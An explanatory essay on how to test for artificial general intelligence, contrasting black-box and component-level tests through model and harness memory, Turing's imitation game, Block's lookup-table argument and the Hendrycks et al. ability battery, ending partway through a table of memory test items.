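# Testing for artificial general intelligence: should behaviour alone decide, or also what is inside the system?

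## What do a black-box test and a component-level test each look at?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a testing framework from Google DeepMind, and add that people now use the term loosely for many kinds of capable system.

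Current definitions of AGI variously emphasise paid work, range of mental abilities and speed of learning, and a system can be far ahead on one of these and behind on another. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

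The disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, objected in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied the most quoted result, declined to call Astra AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking Information Age, "Using what tools, memory, or other forms of scaffolding?" Her question matters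 because Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's games with one memory setup around it and 99.9% with another.

More test results may not settle whether current systems are AGI, because the same evidence can produce different verdicts under different definitions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied five families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. Definitions based on a scale of capability levels, on psychometrics or on skill acquisition did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it. The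 verdicts differed partly because each definition requires a tester to look at different things.

### Two kinds of test

A black-box test scores only a system's inputs and outputs, over any length of time, and ignores how the system produces its outputs. Burnell and colleagues propose to test memory this way. They note that short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain and may have no counterpart in a machine, so they would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. An earlier DeepMind scale of AGI levels also disregarded mechanism. Its lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, defended this choice on practical grounds in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She said that how language models reach their outputs is an important scientific question, but that she and her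 co-authors wanted to acknowledge what the systems were in fact doing.

The definition lets a black-box test run "over any length of time", so a long enough test can score continual learning, which means acquiring and keeping new knowledge and skills during use, after training has ended. A tester can teach a system a card game on Monday, play against it a week later, correct a mistake, and come back after a month to see whether the correction held. The tester still records only inputs and outputs, along with their dates. ARC Prize's games test learning during use on a small scale. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by acting, and the score depends on how many actions that takes compared with people.

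A component-level test is one whose verdict depends on parts. The name covers two practices that have little in common.

One way to test components is to measure abilities separately, with the aids that could stand in for them switched off. Psychologists have long tested people this way. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the method to AI with a battery of tests covering ten abilities, because a system might pass a broad task by using a strength to make up for a weakness. The tester still reads only the system's answers, but the conditions differ from those of an ordinary exam. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that may search the internet while it answers questions about historical events. Its score reflects its ability to search, not its memory for history.

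The other practice is to inspect the mechanism, either by opening the system up or by reasoning from what engineers already know of its construction. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued from behaviour that it does. Vannacci (2026) replied in the same journal, in *AI and the human mind*, that they had treated both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. Engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting tokens (words or pieces of words), and Vannacci takes this to be a sufficient explanation of its output. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that the known mechanism cannot fully account for the behaviour. A high score on an ability test would not show that, however carefully the tester removed the aids.

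A single protocol can mix these approaches. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each mental faculty, but they choose not to examine mechanisms and prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools.

### The parts of a present-day system

Calling an aid "switched off" or "built in" only makes sense once one knows the system's parts. The central part is the model, a trained neural network. Its weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what it computes. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) singles out two properties of such models. They draw their tokens at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Their weights do not change during use, so a model retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

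Anything the model needs to use must therefore be in its context window, the limited amount of text or other data it can take in during one call. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the input, the visible output and, for some models, the hidden reasoning all count towards a single limit. For GPT-4o, an older model, that limit is 128,000 tokens.

The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and decides what to keep between calls. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the context window; and controls such as limits and checks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces these to the single job of giving the model, at every step, what it needs for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading.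 The tools may search the web, run code, or read and write files.

Stored data comes in several forms. A retrieval store is a database of documents or past conversations, and retrieval means searching it and placing the results in the context window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes such a database as long-term memory and the context window as short-term memory, with a scratchpad in between. Saved notes are a simpler form, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes as structured note-taking. The agent writes to storage outside the context window and can pick up its progress in a later session. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter record so that work can continue within the window.

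A harness without compaction needs another way to make room in the model's context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move in a game and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. This kind of forgetting is a setting that an engineer can change without changing the model's weights.

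The system consists of the model, harness, tools and stored data. The model and the system differ greatly in what they can remember, and some notation helps show why. We number the calls t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At call t, a new input xₜ arrives, and the harness holds a stored state sₜ (notes, past messages, database entries). The call then proceeds in three steps.

- The harness builds the context from the store and the new input: cₜ = B(sₜ, xₜ).
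- The model draws an output: yₜ ~ p(y | cₜ; θ), where θ stands for the weights.
- The harness updates the store: sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ).

The weights θ have no index t because they stay the same throughout. Given cₜ, earlier calls don't affect the distribution from which the model draws yₜ. Two calls with identical contexts therefore have identical distributions, and any difference between their answers is due to chance. The model is stateless in the sense that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The system does have a state, because its store sₜ holds traces of earlier inputs. The same question x can therefore have a different context on Thursday than it had on Monday, and get a different answer for that reason.

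The past can affect an answer only through B. A fact stored on disk plays no part in an answer if the harness fails to put it in the context. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) formalises this as a machine in which each model call uses only the context, and the harness must explicitly recover anything stored. For one standard computation of size n, the minimum number of model calls grows in proportion to n²/(C + S) + n, where C is the room in the context and S is the room in the store. Because C and S are added together, space in the store reduces repeated work as much as the same amount of space in the context, up to a constant factor, at least in this idealised case, which holds the model's ability fixed.

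Commercial products have the same split. OpenAI's documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", but its service can store a conversation and continue it across sessions and devices. A developer who continues from a stored response doesn't have to resend the old messages, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain as input, as one would expect if the model has to process the history again each time.

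Testers can run an agent repeatedly from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person. If they restore its files and stored data to an earlier state and keep the model and harness fixed, the next run is a fresh sample from that starting point. *Inference after coding agents* relies on this to reset and replay its agents.

### A name told on Monday and asked for on Tuesday

One item in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery is the question "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that the new accountant's name is Miriam, then opens a new session on Tuesday and asks for the name.

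In one version, the operator erases the store overnight, so Tuesday's context contains the question but nothing about Monday. The model can reply "I don't know" or guess a name, and the guess may occasionally be right because the model draws its words at random. A careful tester would therefore repeat the trial with many names.

Now suppose the harness keeps a notes file. On Monday it saves the line "New accountant: Miriam". On Tuesday either the harness loads the file or the model calls a tool to search it, and the name enters the context along with the question. The model only has to read the name from the context, and its weights are the same as they were before anyone mentioned an accountant.

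In the last version, the operator runs a training job on Monday's conversations, which changes the weights from θ to θ′, and then erases the store as before. Tuesday's context contains no more than it did in the erased-store version, but the right answer is now likely because "Miriam" has a high probability under p(y | c; θ′), which it did not have under p(y | c; θ).

| Overnight | Black-box test of the whole system | Ability test with notes and search switched off | Inspection of the mechanism |
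|---|---|---|---|
| Store erased | Fail | Fail | No trace of the name anywhere |
| Notes file kept | Pass | Fail | The file holds the name; the weights are unchanged |
| Weights updated, store erased | Pass | Pass | The weights have changed; no file holds the name |

A test that stopped on Monday evening would not distinguish the three systems, because the name would still be in the context window and all three would repeat it correctly. With the day's delay, the black-box test groups the notes file with the updated weights, while the ability test groups it with the erased store. The dispute over memory in language models is largely about the notes file, the middle row.

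The ability test also depends on first deciding what counts as an aid. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might take the form of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can train, attach to a model and detach again. If a tester removed the adapter along with the notes, the bottom row would also be "Fail". A tester who removes only the notes has already decided that the adapter is part of the system's memory and the notes are not.

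### Three roles for architecture

Architecture, the way a system's parts fit together, can play three roles in judging whether the system is AGI, and arguments go wrong when people shift from one role to another.

Knowing how a system is built can establish what is being tested. Tuesday's question has no settled result until someone specifies whether the notes file is part of the system. Even the strictest black-box tester needs to know that much, to identify where inputs go in and outputs come out. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are consistent because they come from two systems that use the same model.

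Knowing what is inside a system can be evidence about its untested behaviour. No test covers every situation, so someone who cares only about behaviour may still want to know that the system keeps a name in a file. Such a system may fail when the file goes missing, the search returns the wrong line, or the notes outgrow the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues reason this way when they write that reliance on long context windows fails to scale to tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. Such a claim can be tested by running the system for several weeks, and what it does then outweighs any inference from its design.

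Architecture can also be a requirement in its own right, so that a system built the wrong way falls short whatever it does. Vannacci's demand is of this kind, because no behaviour that the known mechanism explains would satisfy it. Other objections are harder to classify. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information across sessions is generally intelligent, and describes current models as using large context windows or external retrieval to "fake persistence". This complaint is a prediction if "fake" means that the arrangement will fail under heavy use, but a requirement if it means that such persistence would not count even if it never failed. One way to tell is to ask whether the objection would still stand if the system with the notes file got the name right every Tuesday for ten years.

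## Can behaviour alone show that a machine is generally intelligent?

Anyone who would drop the objection after ten years of right answers agrees with Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed judging machines by their conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) opened with the question "Can machines think?" but found it too vague to discuss and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether a digital computer could play the man's part well, with a human as the other player.

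Players in Turing's imitation game communicate by typing, so a machine does not fail because it lacks a human body. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes Turing's remark that the game draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. The questioner can raise any subject, and follow-up questions expose a speaker who has only learned phrases. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He replied to critics who wanted proof of inner feeling that nobody has such proof about other people either, and that we assume by polite convention that everyone thinks.

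Turing offered the test only as a sufficient condition for thinking. A machine might think so differently from us that it failed, and its failure would not show that it couldn't think. He also treated passing as a matter of statistics. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In a 1952 BBC broadcast quoted in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), he imagined a jury that judges many times and sometimes faces a real man, so that it cannot safely say "machine" every time.

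Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. A sentence containing "father" might bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Rapaport, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes friendly conversation from aggressive probing by an expert. People who chat with a language model may think it is intelligent while experts who probe it do not, which helps explain why researchers still disagree about whether such models have passed the Turing test. In Rapaport's view there is no single Turing test, and it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests before many judges.

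### A definition without a judge

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published *Universal Intelligence*, a definition that needs no judge. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote this as a formula for the agent's score, Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, treated purely as a rule. Given everything that has happened so far, π gives the probability of each possible next action.
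- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a board game, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. E contains every environment that a computer program could generate, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
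- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. A ten-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit one about a millionth, so simple environments count most.

This is a purely black-box definition. The formula has no term for the agent's parts, so two agents that follow the same rule get the same score whatever they are made of. Memory raises the score only where it helps the agent earn reward.

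Nobody can compute the score, mainly because of K. To show that a 500-bit program is the shortest one for some environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will. A tester may therefore find shorter programs without knowing whether any of them is the shortest. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, with no limit on how long each may run. Testers have to use a sample of environments and a rough approximation of K.

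The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language can make an environment's shortest program 20 bits longer, which divides its weight by about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this makes the measure subjective.

Since the formula identifies an agent with its rule, one could in principle write out the rule as a table that lists the agent's action for every possible history. The table would have to be finite, but a long enough one could score arbitrarily close to the original agent, because the reward remaining after a late enough cut-off is negligible. By this definition, the table would be almost as intelligent as the agent it copied.

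### The machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block thought that such a table would have no intelligence at all, and in 1981 he used it to make the best-known argument against behavioural definitions of intelligence. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had briefly mentioned the idea of such a table in 1956.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first makes the behaviourist view he opposes as strong as he can. He removes the human judge, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a stupid one, and grants his opponents a satisfactory definition of a "sensible" reply. He also defines intelligence as a capacity rather than actual performance, so that a paralysed person or a genius who plays the fool still counts as intelligent. Conversational intelligence then becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Older objections to behaviourism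 do not refute this definition. For example, a good actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent on every subject without being intelligent.

Block's argument then has six steps.

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything that one of the parties says is sensible. A huge team of programmers could in principle list them all, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point.
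3. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
4. The machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types for an hour, so it has the capacity in question.
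5. It does nothing except search a list, and so it has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity is therefore not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine that Block calls psychologism.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth step, which rests on an intuition. Block supports the intuition with a story in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's move onto the other board, so the two are in effect playing each other. Spectators think he is a genius until they learn his method. Block argues we already accept that good performance can mislead us about intelligence when it only copies someone else's.

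He also thinks the argument extends beyond conversation. An intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver a series of dot pictures, like those in a newspaper. It could have only finitely many experiences in a finite time, and programmers could in principle list those too. The resulting robot would act as sensibly as a person in every situation, but it would look up every movement.

### Could such a table exist?

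The table would be extremely large. With an alphabet of 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30^1000, or about 10^1477, possible conversations of only 1,000 characters, which is about a minute of speech. Most of these are gibberish, but if each character of English carries about one bit of information, about 2^1000, or 10^301, are plausible.

Block estimated that there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, assuming a hundred sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn. Even with a restricted vocabulary, he counts about 10^367 possible inputs per turn and about 10^17,500 table entries for an interview of roughly fifty exchanges. The observable universe contains only about 10^185 Planck volumes, which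 are cubes with sides of 1.6 × 10^−35 metres.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest possible lookup table could cover. A table of N bits covers about log₂(N)/β seconds, where β is the rate at which speech carries information. Shieber sets β at 16.7 bits a second, based on 200 words a minute and five bits a word. He assumes that every Planck volume can hold one bit, which he calls a gross overestimate. A table the size of the universe would then cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. A table filling a universe ten times older would cover 37.2 seconds, because each extra second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000.

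Signals from the far side of the store would also arrive too late to be useful, and allowing for the speed of light lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, with a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, would be enough for 5.6 seconds.

Block had expected this objection and replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible. His opponents were defining intelligence, and he argued that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. For example, a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if no paper clips existed. He added that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, and then the whole table could fit inside a head.

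The reply works against a definition of intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's formula, but less well against Turing. McDermott reports that, according to Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, Turing never meant to define thinking. They read him as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks. A machine that could not exist in the actual world is therefore no counterexample. Testers of AGI also deal only with machines that can exist, since every system they test fits inside a data centre.

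### Inferring the inside from the outside

A defender of the behavioural definition could add that an intelligent system must manage without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Dennett proposed an amendment of this kind to Block in 1978. Block replied that accepting it concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also argued that if the system must avoid exponential growth altogether, human beings may not qualify, since our own methods may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a compact version of his lookup table might qualify.

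In his 2007 paper, Shieber accepts that compactness is an internal property of a system, but argues that a tester can establish it from the outside. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of points and lines differ in structure, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one, scrambles the positions of its points and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks really differ, Peter can always tell, given enough computing power. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. By repeating the test, Victoria can make the risk of error as small as she likes, though she never gets a strict proof.

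Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. Suppose a system can handle fewer than half of all possible exchanges, and a judge tests it on k exchanges drawn at random. The chance that it handles more than three quarters of the sample is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 exchanges and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A system that passes therefore almost certainly has a general capacity, and physical limits rule out a stored list of conversations as the source of that capacity in a system of its size. The judge has thus learned something about the mechanism from behaviour alone. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, and leaves room for other arguments against the test.

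Shieber's calculation assumes that questions are "drawn at random", which weakens it when applied to real tests. Judges ask what occurs to them, and benchmark questions often resemble a model's training material. A system with stored answers to the likely questions could do well on those and badly on the rest, and the answers would fit on a disk. The calculation rules out a table of answers to everything, but not a small one aimed at the test. Testers can remedy this without looking inside the system, by asking, over a long enough period, new questions that the builders could not have foreseen.

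In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson examined what follows if a program must be compact to count as intelligent. If an exponentially large table is not intelligent and a compact program with exactly the same behaviour is, then the difference between exponential and polynomial growth, which computer scientists use to separate infeasible problems from feasible ones, also helps to mark the boundary of mind. Aaronson finds this consequence interesting rather than absurd. But someone who wants behaviour alone to decide would be conceding that the machine's size matters in principle, even if a tester can infer it from outside.

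### Whose intelligence is in the table?

Block argues that the table seems clever because its programmers were clever. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block compares the table to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible answers that come from other people. The difference is that the programmers thought of their answers before the interrogator arrived.

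Block rejects the objection that all programs owe their intelligence to their programmers. If engineers give a machine general means of learning and solving problems, what it then works out is its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents did much to produce it.

McDermott agrees that a table recorded by people should not count, so he asks whether it could come about in another way. He starts with a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, and assumes for the sake of argument that such a program is possible and intelligent. The program runs in a loop, in which it reads a remark, updates its beliefs and replies. Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, often speed up a loop by writing out several of its rounds in full. McDermott imagines a compiler that does this for every round of a one-hour interview and every remark that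 could occur in each. This leaves only a vast set of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, type that", which is Block's table, except that nobody wrote any of its replies. The program's behaviour never changed during the conversion, so McDermott asks at which step it stopped being intelligent.

The lack of a sharp boundary between the original program and the converted version does not show that the two are alike. Taking grains from a heap one at a time eventually leaves no heap, even though there is no sharp boundary there either. The original program works out its reply after it receives a remark, while in the converted version the compiler has already worked out a reply to every possible remark. To do so, the compiler seems to need much the same computation that the original program would have carried out. If a recording of Aunt Bertha's answers does not count as intelligent,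 it is unclear why a recording of her computer model's answers should.

Block's view does not depend on who made the table. He says in a note that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. McDermott concludes only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent. This weakens the intuition behind Block's fifth step but does not prove that the table is intelligent.

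McDermott points out that any computer that runs for a limited time and never returns to an earlier state can be drawn as a branching tree of remarks and replies, even if it reasons its way to every answer. The tree describes what the machine does but not how it gets from one branch to the next. A language model whose harness resupplies the whole conversation at every turn is likewise a fixed rule that leads from the conversation so far to the probabilities of the next reply. Block's table also follows a fixed rule, but Block objects to it because it gets from the conversation to the reply by search alone. A language model's weights fit on ordinary drives, so they cannot hold an entry for each of 10^301 plausible one-minute conversations, and the model must compute most of its replies in some other way. Researchers can try to find out how by looking inside the model.

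### What Block's argument excludes

Block's argument, if it succeeds, shows that at least one kind of internal processing is incompatible with intelligence, however good the behaviour, but not that intelligence requires any particular kind. He makes this explicit with an example in which we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. He writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent after all. Block thinks the lookup table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, though he says he wishes he could be more precise.

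Critics of present-day AI therefore cannot use Block's argument to show that a generally intelligent system must store its memories in its weights or resemble a brain. To use the argument against a particular system, they would have to say which feature of Block's lookup table makes it unintelligent and show that the system shares that feature.

Near the end of the paper, Block goes further and imagines a robot whose computer contains a complete description of your psychology and deduces from it what you would say. He suggests that the robot simulates your thinking without doing any thinking of its own. This would rule out intelligence in far more systems than tables, and Shieber finds it hard to distinguish in spirit from John Searle's Chinese room, a better-known argument that manipulating symbols can never amount to understanding. Block called the robot only "arguably" unintelligent, and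 Shieber reports that Block said in 2002 that the passage goes too far. The argument can therefore safely rely only on the table.

### The same dispute in 2026

Chen and colleagues revived Turing's position in a *Nature* commentary, saying that current AI has human-level intelligence. They hold machines to the same standard as people, which is enough breadth of ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and enough depth within each. They use clear cases of general intelligence to judge how much is enough, and they don't require perfection.

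The philosopher Edward Feser replied that the commentary gives no serious definition of intelligence and so no serious way to detect it. He regards its "cascade of evidence" as a stale appeal to the Turing test, which he says cannot by its nature tell real intelligence from a clever simulation. In his view, it addresses only what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent, not what would make it intelligent. The blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes him at length.

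The distinction is sound, and Block's table illustrates it. But it counts against the commentary only if the commentary defines intelligence as performance. Doctors diagnose diseases from symptoms without supposing that the symptoms are the disease, and extensive and varied evidence can justify a conclusion without strictly proving it. Feser could overturn the conclusion only by identifying something that real intelligence has and a language model lacks, as Block did for the table. The blog post offers a candidate when it claims that an AI model is only code, follows its script, and has no intelligence beyond that of its coders. Block refused to rely on this principle because it would exclude every possible program, including one that learned as people do.

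Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, makes a different objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). He argues that fluent language used to be a sign of thought and that engineers have now built machines to produce that sign. He says it is circular to use the same test to build a system and to evaluate it. He attributes the commentary's mistake to functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were.

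Philosophers usually call that view behaviourism. Functionalism, as Block defines it, identifies mental states by their causal roles, including their effects on one another inside the system. A functionalist can deny that the lookup table thinks, because nothing in it plays the role of a belief or an intention.

Salvaggio's charge of circularity is a reasonable point about evidence. A pupil who has practised on the exam paper may get full marks and know little, and sounding knowledgeable is likewise weaker evidence of knowledge in a system trained to sound that way. This is a reason to test the system on things nobody trained it for, but it does not show that the system would fail. Salvaggio himself accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to distinguish from one that can, because code either runs or does not.

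Salvaggio's other examples concern experience and companionship rather than ability, so more testing would not answer them. A chatbot may console a lonely person with words, he writes, but it cannot provide presence, and it cannot have had the experience of a police baton in its back. Someone could accept these objections entirely and still agree with Chen and colleagues about general intelligence as they define it. Salvaggio describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, and adds that other people may describe it differently. He worries mainly that the word "intelligence" leads people to trust a system in matters where it only appears to have judgement.

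Rapaport defends Turing, though he does not think that AI has yet reproduced human cognition and says that language models' answers are not trustworthy. He argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent, because that determines how they treat its answers. A person who accepts the AI summary at the top of a search page has, in effect, acted as a judge in a Turing test and passed the machine. This plausibly explains how the word "intelligent" comes to spread, but it doesn't help a tester find out whether the judge was right.

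### Definitions that require particular parts

Some researchers have gone further than Block and written required parts into the definition. The "True Intelligence" proposal of 2025 lists six. Five are supposed to be measurable: senses that work together in a body, built-in core directives, the ability to form new schemata (mental frameworks for organising experience), many closely connected expert modules, and a layer that coordinates them. The sixth, "interconnectedness", is unmeasurable, and the proposal links it to consciousness. A system's level of AGI, from one to five, depends on how many of the measurable parts it has.

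The parts in the proposal are drawn from the human brain, and part of the argument for them is that they give engineers a plan to work from, which performance-based definitions do not. That may justify building such parts, but it is a poor reason to deny the name AGI to a system that has only three of them but can do everything a person can. Block's Martians could be in that position. Each part would need its own argument that some ability is impossible without it, and if there were such an argument, testing for the ability would work just as well.

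AGITB, a test bed that Matej Šprogar published in 2025, requires a system to start without any pretraining and learn to predict streams of binary signals, with no words or images to draw on. Šprogar designed the tests so that a system could not pass by memorisation or brute force, and he knew of no AI system that met all the criteria.

If a system starts with nothing stored, as AGITB requires, whatever it later predicts correctly must come from what it learned during the test rather than from a hidden table. This makes the test better evidence about learning, but the requirement would need a separate defence as a condition for general intelligence, because human beings do not start empty. A newborn's brain already has what evolution built into it, and the educated adult whom Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard also has decades of schooling. A pretrained system that learned new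 games, languages and trades as quickly as that adult would still be ineligible for AGITB, because eligibility does not depend on how well a system learns.

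## Why did one test of separate abilities give GPT-5 zero for long-term memory?

AGITB excludes pretrained models such as GPT-5, but the set of tests that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 allows them. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on it, with none of the ten points for storing new long-term memories. *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, from the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, describes memory storage as the critical bottleneck. Henning concludes in *Continual Learning* that the field has made effectively no progress on it, and that this makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. Whether the zero supports such conclusions depends on what the testers asked and what they switched off.

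### Ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence

The battery follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human mental abilities, which also underlies almost all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across people. If people who remember long strings of digits also tend to remember long strings of words, whatever their vocabulary, one underlying ability probably contributes to both scores.

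The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail. The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed. The top level is a single general factor, included because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

These correlations hold for people but may not hold for machines. An adult who can do calculus can almost always remember a new colleague's name the next day, so an employer need not test both. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore test each ability separately. They also give all ten abilities the same weight, because they do not claim to know which matter most in an AI system.

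| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
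| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate access to stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

"Retrieval" in this table means access to what the model learned in training, not searching an external store. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in every ability except speed and the two kinds of long-term memory.

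Anyone can grade a system using the framework's task descriptions and examples, but grading takes judgement, so two graders may arrive at different totals. Most points are all or nothing, so a zero does not prove a complete absence of ability. The paper's own discussion section gives current models' storage score as "near 0%".

Most people would not get full marks on this test. A system gets all the points for induction only if it reaches the 90th percentile of human scores on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract patterns, so roughly nine people in ten would lose at least one point there. The paper acknowledges that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, and that a college degree doesn't guarantee such a score.

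### Nine kinds of memory item

The set of tests for memory storage has nine kinds of item. In each, the tester presents something new, lets the system have other experiences, and then asks about what was presented.

| What the system must keep | Points | Example | Experience in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between faces, voices, details and names | 2 | Name a cartoon alien from its picture | 48 hours' worth |
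| A user's preferences and corrections | 1 | Use the Oxford comma without a reminder | A week's worth |
| A procedure | 1 | Encrypt a message with a cipher, given only the cipher's name | 48 hours' or a week's worth |
| The gist of a story | 1 | Explain the conflicts in a new 3,000-word story | 48 hours' worth |
| The gist of a film | 1 | Explain a character's motives | 48 hours' worth |
| Events and their context | 1 | Summarise last week's conversations | A week |
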